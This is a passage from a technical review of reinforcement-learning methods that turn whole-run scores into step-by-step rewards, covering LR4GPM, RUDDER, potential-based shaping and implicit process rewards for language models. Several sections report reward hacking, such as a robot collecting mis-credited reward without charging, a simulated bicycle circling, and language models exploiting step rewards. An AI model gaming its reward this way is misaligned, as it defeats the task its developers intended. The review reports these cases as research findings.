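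The designer already knows ρ, but ρ̂ is learned as well because the true ρ takes a completion rate, a time and two distances as inputs, and the components of r̂ need not correspond to these. Qian and colleagues explain that a learned ρ̂ can also compensate for errors in the reward network. The step-by-step rewards help train the policy because they let a critic (the value function in an actor-critic method) predict the reward over the rest of a run from any point in it, and they may be denser than the metric's feedback.

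Qian and colleagues also tried simpler approximations. One was a network that predicts the metric directly from a state and action. Since the metric is a function of averages, each training example requires many runs from the same state, so the environment must be able to restart from any state. Another approximation learned a single reward and a separate discount factor for each time step. Neither could approximate a nonlinear metric well.

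### The exact gradient

In the third step, r̂ and ρ̂ stay fixed while the policy learns to maximise ρ̂ of its average returns. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, derive the exact gradient of such an objective. Let xᵢ be the expected return from reward component i, and f the function that combines the components. The chain rule again gives a weighted sum,

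∇f = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇xᵢ, where wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the current averages.

Each ∇xᵢ is an ordinary policy gradient. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the action probabilities depend on the policy's parameters θ. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so only the later ones count:

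∇xᵢ = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Σ_{h≥t} γʰ rᵢ(s_h, a_h)].

Substituting this into the first equation and rearranging the sums gives

∇f = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Σ_{h≥t} γʰ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(s_h, a_h)].

The last sum, Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, is a single scalar reward, so an ordinary policy gradient method can use it to update the policy. Equivalently, the advantage of an action is Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ, the weighted sum of its advantages for each reward component.

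For a driving policy whose averages match those of the twenty runs above, the weights are 0.24 for completing a mission, −0.28 for the share of the permitted time used, −0.1 for the distance from the centre as a share of W, and 0.5 for the share of the route covered. These weights give each run an ordinary score.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), one of whom, Paul Weng, also co-wrote LR4GPM, had already used this gradient with known rewards in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to serve several users fairly, using a metric that sorts the users from worst off to best off and gives each half the weight of the one before. The gradient uses the same weights, which change only when two users swap places in the ranking. They added the gradient to two standard algorithms and tested these on a conservation problem with sea otters and the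 abalone they eat, on traffic lights at an intersection, and on the Iroko network simulator with 16 hosts. In all three, the modified algorithms scored higher on the fairness metric than the originals.

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the weights in the exact gradient from a limited number of runs, which can bias them. For the network metric, log(throughput) − δ log(delay), the weight on throughput is 1 divided by average throughput. If the true average is 2, the weight should be 0.5. But if small batches give estimates of 1 and 3 equally often, the estimated weights are 1 and 1/3, which average 0.67. Bai and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs.

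Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much extra data is needed because of the bias. Earlier policy gradient methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best score, so halving the error took 16 times as much data. The best possible rate is 1/ε², at which halving the error takes four times as much. Ganesh and Aggarwal reach this rate with an estimator that combines batches of different sizes. If f is smooth enough, a standard algorithm reaches the same rate without that estimator.

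These guarantees apply to concave functions. The driving score is not concave, because of the product in its first term, but even a small batch gives unbiased estimates of its weights, since the weight on completion depends linearly on the average time and the weight on time depends linearly on the completion rate.

### How LR4GPM's policy update differs

LR4GPM trains its policy with an extended version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. Let ω be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

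min(ω · A, clip(ω) · A),

where clip keeps ω between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the policy gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round of updates. Qian and colleagues leave this formula alone and change the advantage A to

ρ̂(R̄ₜ) − ρ̂(V(sₜ)).

Here R̄ₜ is the discounted sum of learned rewards from step t onwards, averaged over a batch of trajectories. V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction of the same quantities from the current state. The critic learns each component separately by minimizing the squared error.

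If ρ̂ is a weighted sum, this formula uses the same weights as the exact gradient. If ρ̂ is curved, the two can rank actions differently, because the formula applies ρ̂ to the rest of the run while the metric depends on averages over whole runs. Suppose the metric is the product of two averages, currently 10 and 5. Late in a run, the critic's estimates for the rest of the run are 1 for the first quantity and 2 for the second. An action would add 0.5 to the first and take 0.5 from the second. The exact gradient's weights are 5 and 10, so the action is worth 0.5 · 5 − 0.5 · 10 = −2.5 and the policy should avoid it. Under LR4GPM's formula, the action looks like an improvement because it raises the product from 1 · 2 = 2 to 1.5 · 1.5 = 2.25.

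A second problem is that R̄ₜ is an average over the batch. With 20 trajectories, only a twentieth of R̄ₜ comes from the trajectory that contains the action, and the rest adds noise. For a linear ρ̂, the expected update points in the right direction but is a twentieth of the correct size. The implementation may work differently, because the paper's hyperparameter tables include a setting for generalised advantage estimation, which calculates advantages separately for each trajectory.

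Qian and colleagues say that they could not reuse the method from the fairness study, which they describe as applying ρ to a list of advantages. That would make no sense for many metrics. A metric that takes logarithms, for example, would have no real value for negative advantages, which are common. But the chain rule multiplies advantages by the slopes of ρ at the current averages, without applying ρ to the advantages themselves. LR4GPM could do the same with ρ̂. None of the paper's experiments compares the two updates on the same learned rewards.

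### Keeping the training stable

When the reward changes during training, the policy may be learning to maximize a reward that is already out of date. To slow the changes, LR4GPM keeps an older copy of the reward network, called the *target network*, and trains the policy on a weighted sum of the old and new rewards. When Qian and colleagues removed the target network in the driving task, scores fell and varied more between runs.

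They also set the learning rates so that the reward network learns at least as fast as the critic, and the critic at least as fast as the policy. In the driving task the rates were 0.0051, 0.0003 and 0.0001, respectively. The ordering comes from actor-critic theory, in which a slow learner is almost stationary relative to a fast one. The critic can then adjust to changes in the policy, and the reward network can adjust to changes in both. The paper does not test training without this ordering.

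The reward may also become accurate only for mediocre runs, leaving the policy stuck producing them. LR4GPM counters this with two forms of optimism. The first, optimistic sampling, discards low-scoring sets in step 2. In the driving task, the algorithm draws 84 sets of 20 trajectories and keeps the best 64, so the reward network learns mainly to predict the better runs. Without this selection, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

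The second is the optimistic policy update in step 4. Starting from the same policy, the algorithm collects several batches of runs, updates the policy separately on each batch, tests the resulting policies on the metric, and keeps the one that scores highest. It made 16 candidates in the driving and network tasks and eight in the others. Removing this step made little difference at first and a moderate difference later. The test also corrects some errors in the policy update, since an update that lowers the true score is unlikely to be chosen. However, because the scores are noisy, picking the highest favours candidates that scored well by chance.

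Finally, the components of r̂ may all learn the same thing, which would leave ρ̂ with only one number to work with. LR4GPM therefore rewards the network for keeping the components' returns apart, as measured by

λ Σᵢ,ⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)²,

where Rᵢ is a trajectory's return from component i and λ sets the importance of diversity relative to accuracy. In the driving task this substantially improved the score and made training more stable. Qian and colleagues also tried three measures of distance between probability distributions, and the squared difference worked best.

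### Tests with a hidden reward

The experiments cover six tasks in three simulators. For each method and task, Qian and colleagues searched for good hyperparameters using five random seeds per configuration, then reran the best configuration with 20 new seeds. They report the results as learning curves.

Four of the tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the agent applies forces to the joints of a simulated body to make it move forward. In Reacher, it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. All four have a built-in reward for each step. LR4GPM received only the discounted total of these rewards for each trajectory, as a performance metric. The baseline was ordinary PPO, which received the built-in reward at every step. Both methods trained for a million steps.

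LR4GPM nearly matched PPO in the three movement tasks, with the largest gap in Walker2D. This is good evidence that it can learn useful step-by-step rewards from total returns. But the metric in these tasks is an ordinary return, so they do not test the parts of the method that handle nonlinearity.

In Reacher, LR4GPM did better than PPO. The paper's appendix defines Reacher's reward as minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort. This reward is already dense, since it changes whenever the arm moves. Qian and colleagues attribute LR4GPM's advantage to replacing a sparse reward with a dense one, so the advantage must have another cause. One candidate is the optimistic policy update, which PPO did not have.

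The trajectories were also short, between 32 and 64 steps in all six tasks according to the hyperparameter tables. Dividing a total among 50 steps is much easier than dividing it among several thousand, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on the long tasks where sparse feedback causes the most trouble.

### Tests against hand-written rewards

The network task is closer to the situation that motivates the method, where people have a score but no obvious reward. The agent in Iroko observes traffic statistics and sets the percentage of maximum bandwidth each host may use. Qian and colleagues compared LR4GPM with PPO trained on Iroko's hand-written reward, using the best of several values they tried for the reward's queue penalty ω. They also tested a simpler form of reward learning that fits a separate reward to each component of the metric.

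After a million steps, LR4GPM scored highest, although it took slightly longer to converge. The simpler form of reward learning did about as well as the hand-written reward. Because the hand-written reward also favours fairness between hosts, some of LR4GPM's lead may come from optimising the right quantity rather than from guiding the policy better.

The driving task has stronger baselines. The competition took place in SMARTS, a simulator for research on driving in traffic. Qian and colleagues trained PPO agents on the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up. They also tested a single learned scalar reward and a REINFORCE-like algorithm that optimises the metric directly. LR4GPM scored highest, and both hand-written rewards produced good results. The single learned reward did worse than LR4GPM, as one would expect from the product in the scoring formula, and the REINFORCE-like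 algorithm failed to reach a good score.

The paper's abstract claims that LR4GPM outperformed the winner of the competition, which goes further than the experiment, where LR4GPM was compared with new agents trained on the winner's and runner-up's rewards. The organisers' announcement, DAI 2020's *DAI2020 SMARTS Competition of Autonomous Driving* (2020), states that entrants submitted finished agents and that an academic committee decided the final ranking from the automated scores, each solution's technical merits and a conference presentation. The single-car track covered long routes with intersections, merges and roundabouts. LR4GPM learned its reward for one loop-shaped map and was tested on the same scenario, while the winner had to write a reward for the whole competition.

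The comparison also leaves out an important control, PPO with selection on the metric. LR4GPM uses the metric throughout training, both to fit the reward and to choose between policies, whereas the PPO agents learn only from their hand-written rewards. An engineer could easily add selection to PPO by making 16 updated versions of the policy in each round and keeping the one with the best score on the metric. Without that control, it is unclear how much of LR4GPM's advantage comes from the learned reward and how much from repeated selection. The ablation suggests that selection accounts for only part of LR4GPM's performance, but it doesn't show how much selection would improve the PPO agents.

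Selection also uses environment steps. Qian and colleagues evaluate each policy on five sets of trajectories, with 20 trajectories per set in the driving task. Testing 16 candidates therefore takes 1,600 runs, or 80,000 steps at 50 steps per run. The paper does not state whether the step counts on its learning curves include these tests. If they do not, LR4GPM used considerably more experience than the baselines it appears to beat.

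### Requirements and later work

LR4GPM only needs ρ's value for each set of trajectories, although Qian and colleagues assume that ρ is known and differentiable. It never calculates ρ's gradient, because training uses the gradients of ρ̂ and the reward network. A program that returned a score for any set of recorded trajectories would therefore be enough, though a smooth ρ is easier for a polynomial to approximate. A competition server that accepts only finished policies wouldn't work, because LR4GPM has to score sets of old trajectories from several different policies.

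The method also replaces some of the work of writing a reward with tuning an algorithm. The published tables list 20 settings for LR4GPM and nine for PPO, and the best values differ between tasks. In the driving task, where the baselines were strongest, the researchers found them with an automatic search. A computer can do this tuning by checking the metric, which is an advantage over reward engineering, but it still takes many complete training runs.

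The results would be difficult to reproduce from the paper alone. It includes a promise to release code after publication but no link to any. The hyperparameter tables omit the degree of the polynomial ρ̂ and the number of reward components in the network and driving tasks. The paper also has no table of final scores to check a new implementation against. All the evidence about hand-written rewards comes from one network layout and one driving scenario.

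Later methods still alternate between reward and policy but rely less on regression. *ORSO* (2024) starts with a collection of candidate reward functions and chooses between them while policies are training, judging each candidate by how well its policy scores on the task's own reward. The usual approach of training a policy to convergence on every candidate devotes as much time to bad rewards as to good ones. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a second model to write the rewards. The model proposes a formula built from simple components, a policy trains on it for a fixed period, and the policy's success rate or accuracy becomes the model's reward. Both methods judge a reward by the policy it produces rather than by how well it predicts the metric.

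### When the true reward is known but expensive

Squared-error fitting is simpler when every step has a true reward that is just slow to calculate, as in the molecule and aerofoil tasks of Eberhard and colleagues. They estimate that simulating the drag on an aerofoil takes about ten minutes on one processor core, while a neural network can predict it in about a millisecond. Training on the network's predictions, with occasional true calculations to keep the network accurate, was 50 to 3,000 times faster than training on the true reward.

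Like LR4GPM, this method has to keep its reward accurate in places the policy has only just reached, but it can learn from true values for individual designs. A driving score is a single number for 20 whole runs, and many different step-by-step rewards would reproduce that number.

Drug designers use learned models on a large scale to predict rewards that take a lot of computation. REINVENT, which AstraZeneca uses in most of its drug discovery programmes, generates molecules and improves them by reinforcement learning. In *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design*, the method generates a batch of molecules at each training step and runs a compute-heavy calculation, such as fitting the molecule into a protein, on only some of them. A model trained on all the results so far predicts the scores of the others, and the agent learns from both the calculated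 and predicted scores.

In *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a more accurate but much slower calculation. In each cycle, REINVENT trains on a model's predictions of how strongly molecules will bind to a target protein. The researchers then group the new molecules by structure, choose 100 with the highest scores across the groups, simulate them in detail and retrain the model on the results. They simulated about 5,500 molecules in all. This took roughly 46,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight GPU-hours per molecule, so using the simulation as the reward for every molecule REINVENT generates would be impractical.

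A strong binder is useless if chemists cannot make it, so the reward also includes a score for ease of synthesis. REINVENT typically combines its scores with a geometric mean, which prevents the agent from neglecting any one of them. With equal weights, a molecule that scores 0.9 for binding and 0.1 for synthesis gets 0.5 from an ordinary average but only 0.3 from a geometric mean. Klähn and colleagues improved binding and ease of synthesis together, as judged by simulation and synthesis-planning software. For the most detailed synthesis score, they had to train the agent on simpler criteria first, because it otherwise had difficulty converging.

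These methods use their limited true evaluations on promising candidates, for much the same reason that LR4GPM discards its worst sets of trajectories. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) tests this reasoning in searches by language-model agents, which decide what to try next using a surrogate model that approximates the true evaluation. In controlled experiments, the surrogate's overall accuracy could improve without the search finding anything better, because the improvement was on candidates that didn't affect the choice. Using true evaluations on the candidates with the highest expected improvement took far fewer evaluations than checking everything. Over 100 episodes of a discovery benchmark called MADE, this approach also found better candidates on average than checking at random or never updating the surrogate. The study did not test the approach with reinforcement learning, where the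 policy changes along with the model.

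## Dividing a trajectory's score among its steps

LR4GPM fits its reward to the scores of whole sets of runs. When the metric scores each trajectory separately, an algorithm can solve a simpler regression problem: find a reward for every step such that the rewards along a trajectory add up to its score. This is *return decomposition*. In its most direct form, the algorithm minimises

Σ_τ [ν(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)]²

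over the recorded trajectories.

No step comes with its own score, but the algorithm can work one out because the same steps occur in different combinations. Suppose a run with steps a and b scores 5, a run with a and c scores 4, and a run with b and c scores 3. The three scores add up to 12, and each step appears in two runs, so a + b + c = 6. Subtracting each run's score from 6 gives the value of the step missing from that run, so c = 1, b = 2 and a = 3.

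The method cannot determine the separate values of steps that always occur together. If the only runs are {a, b} with a score of 5 and {a, b, c} with a score of 6, then c must be worth 1, but a and b could be worth any two numbers that sum to 5, such as 3 and 2 or −95 and 100. This is harmless as long as the agent keeps doing both. But suppose the delivery robot has always plugged itself in after returning to the depot, and the regression assigns all the credit to returning. The robot can then collect the full reward by driving to the depot and leaving again without charging.

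### Return equivalence

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call two decision problems *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if every trajectory also has the same expected return in both. A policy's expected return is

Σ_τ P(τ|π) G(τ),

and the rewards have no effect on the probabilities P(τ|π). Moving reward from one step to another without changing any trajectory's total G(τ) therefore leaves every policy's expected return as it was, so the best policies stay the best. The argument assumes no discounting, since a discounted reward gains value when it moves earlier.

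The timing of the reward still affects learning. Suppose the robot's operator gives it the day's parcel count as a single reward at five o'clock. A policy gradient method that credits each action with all the reward that follows it will credit a left turn at four o'clock with the morning's deliveries. If the operator instead gives a reward for each parcel on delivery, the same turn gets credit only for deliveries made after four.

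Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, measured the effect of delaying each reward by a fixed number of steps. Their agents had to identify which of eight intervals contained a number, 256 times in a row. The delay left the optimal policy unchanged, but performance fell as the delay grew. In a pole-balancing task, performance did not decline steadily, perhaps because that kind of control tolerates delay.

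### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, which adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, is closely related. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it preserves the optimal policies. The reason is visible in the total of the added rewards over T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. If the starting potential is also zero, the total stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore treat shaping as a special case of moving reward between steps.

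Shaping makes the delivery robot's loop outside the door worthless. A similar loop occurred in a real experiment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

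The proof that shaping is safe works action by action. Shaping changes the optimal action values from Q\*(s, a) to

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the actions keep the same order. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. More kinds are safe in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

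The ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function. In a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with Φ has the same effect on learning as using Φ as the initial estimate of the action values.

Shaping also explains the ambiguity in return decomposition. If the state between steps a and b has a potential of 2 and all other potentials are zero, shaping turns rewards of 3 and 2 into 5 and 0. Scores of whole trajectories cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version whose potential is zero at the start and end of every trajectory. True shaping would also subtract 2 from the reward for leaving the middle state in any other way, such as driving off without charging. A regression trained on data with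 no examples of this would not necessarily include the subtraction.

### RUDDER and its successors

Shaping adds guidance but leaves the original reward at the end of the run, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues say it can still make learning exponentially slow. Their method, RUDDER, moves the reward itself. The ideal reward for a step is the change in the expected final score:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

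Suppose the robot's expected total is 16 parcels, and it then leaves the depot on a low battery, which lowers that total to 12. It immediately receives a reward of −4. Under this scheme the expected sum of later rewards is always zero, so the agent can compare actions by averaging the rewards that immediately follow them.

Since the true expectations are unknown, RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the final score from the run so far. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this prediction. These changes also telescope, so they sum to the last prediction. RUDDER adds any difference between that prediction and the true score to the reward at the end, so the total equals the true score even when the predictions are poor. A plain least-squares decomposition has no such correction, and its errors can change which policy is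 best.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent earned small rewards for moving away from a bomb, but visiting the bomb to defuse it brought a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned faster than every alternative, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay of the reward. The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. PPO with RUDDER scored higher than PPO alone on 29 games and lower on 23. If each game were a fair coin toss, RUDDER would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The clearest gains were in four games the researchers had selected because their rewards were delayed. They warn that the LSTM takes time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

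Later methods mostly simplified the predictor. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several of them. One is the direct least-squares fit, and another, IRCR, divides each score equally among the steps. In the earlier example, IRCR would give a a share of 2.5 in one run and 2 in the other, an average of 2.25. The averages for b and c would be 2 and 1.75. These averages rank a, b and c correctly, but the gaps between them are much smaller than the true ones. A third method, randomised return decomposition, fits the score using a random selection of each trajectory's steps, which reduces the computation needed for long trajectories but makes the estimates less accurate.

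*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) retests RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which a single decision at the start determines the outcome 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task. Selvakumar's own method, which uses a statistical test to find the parts of the state that actions control and assigns credit only there, needed 1,532. The test is practical only when the state consists of a few numbers that the agent can fully observe.

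### Token rewards from a final verdict

A language model's answer is also a trajectory. Its actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the metric is often applied only once, at the end, to check whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. An *outcome reward model* scores the whole answer, while a *process reward model* scores each step. People can label the steps, but this is expensive. An algorithm can instead estimate a step's value by having the model finish the answer many times from that point. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that this takes about ten times as many samples as judging complete answers.

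*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced a way to avoid both costs. It defines the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = β log[π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)],

where π_ref is a fixed language model, π_φ is a copy that undergoes training, and β sets the scale. Training adjusts π_φ until r(y) predicts the verdict. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum, and each token has its own reward:

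rₜ = β log[π_φ(yₜ|y_<t)/π_ref(yₜ|y_<t)].

Here y_<t stands for the question and the tokens before yₜ. If β = 1, π_φ gives two tokens twice the probability that π_ref does, and the two models match on the probability of every other token, then each of those two tokens gets log 2 and the rest get 0. The total, log 4, corresponds to an 80% chance that the answer is correct.

This is return decomposition with a classification loss instead of squared error. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) applies the idea to machine translation and interprets the running total as a Q-value, so that each token's reward is the difference between successive Q-values, as in RUDDER's ideal case. But the verdicts constrain only the totals, so the division among tokens depends on how the network generalises. *rePIRL* (2026) singles out the assumption that the final reward decomposes perfectly into individual step rewards. However,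 *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that additional training on step labels brought no improvement.

Cui and colleagues built this reward into a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. In each round, the language model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard, updates the reward model on the program's verdicts, and calculates the token rewards. It then trains the language model on both the token rewards and the verdicts. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model. Training it requires only verdicts, so PRIME can keep updating it as the language model's answers change, which Cui and colleagues found essential.

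PRIME and training on verdicts alone started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. After 240 steps each, PRIME averaged 41.0% on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for verdicts alone. Training on verdicts alone needed 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same training reward. But every PRIME step also trains a second network of the same size, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in samples.

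PRIME accepts only pass-or-fail outcomes, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025). That paper's method compares pairs of trajectories instead, and fits the step rewards so that the better trajectory has the higher total:

P(τ₁ is better than τ₂) = σ(Σₜ rₜ(τ₁) − Σₜ rₜ(τ₂)),

where the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. Any metric that can rank two trajectories is enough. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists further ways of learning step rewards without step labels, such as FreePRM, which uses the final verdict to assign a provisional label to every step.

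### Chains that fail at their weakest link

All of these methods add up the steps' contributions, but one wrong step can ruin a proof however good the others are. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, therefore replace the sum. Their model, LCA, estimates the probability pₜ that the reasoning up to step t contains an error. The natural score for the whole chain is the largest of these probabilities. But when they trained on this score, the model learned to judge only the complete answer, because that contains all the information needed to predict the verdict. It gave every earlier point the same meaningless value.

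Their solution is a weighted average in which higher error probabilities count for more:

Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

The result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the plain average when α is large. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5 and the weighted average with α = 0.2 is 0.89. Every step still has some influence, so the model has to learn about all of them. LCA was better than other models trained on outcomes at locating errors and at picking the best of several answers. The labels are still imperfect because a chain with a wrong step can reach the right answer by luck.

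Jia and colleagues criticise methods that score a step by its effect on the chance of success, because that chance depends on what the model does next. The criticism is fair when the aim is to find the mistake, but the effect on success is what matters for training a policy. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach.

### Redistribution between segments of reasoning

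*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to long chains of reasoning and uses the language model itself as the predictor. It splits the reasoning into segments at line breaks and similar markers, then merges neighbouring segments in which the model's predictions had little uncertainty. After each segment, it calculates the model's probability of now producing the reference answer and its probability of producing the reference solution. A segment's share of the reward depends on how much it raises these probabilities. The calculation only evaluates existing text, so the model does not have to write any continuations.

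They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and compared RREDCoT with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives every token in an answer the same credit. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and the other two benchmarks also test mathematics.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
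| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five benchmarks. Each AIME has 30 questions, and the model answered each one eight times, so RREDCoT got 14 more answers right out of 240 in 2024, four fewer in 2025 and eight more in 2026. It also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and the extra could have been used for more GRPO training.

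RUDDER's guarantee applies only loosely here, for two reasons. First, return equivalence requires the shares to add up to 1. In the main experiment, the researchers divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values, so the total is less than 1 whenever a segment lowers the probability of success. Second, the update credits each segment with its own share and ignores those of later segments. This is correct only under an ideal redistribution, where later segments contribute nothing on average.

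The method also needs a reference solution. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used the model's own answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than published GRPO-trained models on three of five benchmarks and worse on the other two.

### Exact credit for turns

In some tasks the metric can score an unfinished run, so no predictor is needed. *Turns Matter* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains models that watch a video as it plays and decide at each turn whether to speak or stay silent. The score is three times the quality of the replies minus several penalties, one of which is twice the share of replies that repeat earlier ones. Because this share is a ratio, each new reply changes the effect of earlier replies on the score, so the score is not a sum over turns.

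Their method, TurnWise, scores the run up to turn t as if the model stayed silent from then on. If Uₜ is that score, the credit for turn t is

rₜ = Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁.

Any score can be split by crediting each step with the change in the running score, just as a minimum can be written as a sum of changes. The credits add up exactly to the final score. Suppose silence scores 0, the first reply brings the quality to 0.5, the second repeats the first, and the third raises the quality to 0.6. Counting only quality and repetition, the running score is 1.5, then 0.5, then 1.13, so the replies are credited with 1.5, −1 and 0.63. About half of the third reply's credit comes from lowering the share of repetitions from a half to a third. The split also reproduces any oddities in the metric.

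TurnWise trains each turn on the credit from that turn onwards, compared with the average of other runs at the same turn, so an early success no longer rewards the repetition that follows it. In the training data, 722 repetitive replies occurred in runs with above-average scores, and TurnWise gave 432 of them a negative signal. It also weights every turn equally in training, so a long reply doesn't count more than a decision to stay silent.

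With a 3-billion-parameter model, TurnWise scored 43.6 on ProactiveVQA, a test of the quality and timing of replies, against 39.6 for the best method that gave all turns the same credit. On a separate test of timing, the scores were 21.6 and 17.7. Turn-level credit alone raised the ProactiveVQA score to 43.1 but also raised the share of repetitive replies from 6% to 16%. Adding equal weighting brought that share back to 6%. The timing results look fragile, because applying a quarter, a half and three quarters of the credit correction gave scores of 16.7, 10.5 and 9.7, while the full correction gave 21.6.

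*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses potential-based shaping for conversations in which two agents must agree on a plan. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact. In one scenario, Leo offers to help Maya with a presentation, and the versions differ in whether Maya can attend. After every turn, PaCPO, the paper's method, asks the agent what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. The potential is 0.25 if the plan works in the agent's own version, plus 0.1 if the facts have come out and the plan from the other version would fail. A question that reveals why Leo's first plan is wrong can therefore add 0.35 to the reward for that turn. The potential is zero at the start and finish, so the reward for the last turn is 0.35 lower and the total stays the same.

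PaCPO reached a verified plan in 28.3% of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0% for PPO trained on the final score alone and 26.3% for GRPO. These gaps of eight and five tasks could be due to chance. Two other methods that assign credit to steps, GiGPO and GraphGPO, scored 24.6% and 24.2%. They compare actions taken from the same state in different runs, and two free-form conversations rarely pass through the same state.

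### Whether step rewards beat the final score

Moving reward between steps cannot raise the best achievable score, so the disagreement is about how quickly the score improves during training. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that this speed also affects the final result, because training on reasoning never fully converges in practice.

The final score is a noisy measure of each step's value, but it is right on average. Over enough runs, useful steps occur more often in the high-scoring ones and so become more likely. Step rewards can reduce the noise, but they can also bias training, depending on how they are used. TurnWise subtracts only the credit given to earlier turns, which the current action cannot affect, so a poor split adds noise without favouring the wrong action. PRIME adds a learned reward to the final score, so an error in that reward can favour the wrong action every time.

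*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect step rewards also sums their errors, and that the model can exploit steps whose rewards are mistakenly high. To limit this, a method called PURE transforms the step rewards before adding them up. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some runs with step rewards degenerated into reward hacking, and the researchers evaluated the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

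Cui and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that the leading models relied on verifiable outcomes and had shown no meaningful progress with dense rewards. Pu and colleagues' success on AppWorld a year later also came from an all-or-nothing reward. Selvakumar, however, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AppWorld from 35.4% to 45.8% by giving extra credit for actions that changed something in the simulated apps. Selvakumar trained only one model with the extra credit and one without, so chance could explain much of the difference.

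A fair test would give both sides the same amount of computation, since a method that relies only on the final score can use the computation it saves to make more attempts. PRIME trains a second network, RREDCoT evaluates the reference solution after every segment, and PaCPO generates a tentative plan after every turn. TurnWise comes closest to a fair test because it reuses existing evaluations and needs no additional runs. This works because staying silent is always an option and the metric can score a conversation that stops early. Half-finished proofs and programs are much harder to score.

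## How much data is needed when only whole trajectories are scored

A metric that scores only finished runs gives the learner one number per run, however many steps the run contains. Several theoretical papers work out how many runs a learner needs in this setting. Their results omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they show roughly how the number of runs grows with the size of the problem, but not the exact number.

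### Trajectory feedback and regret

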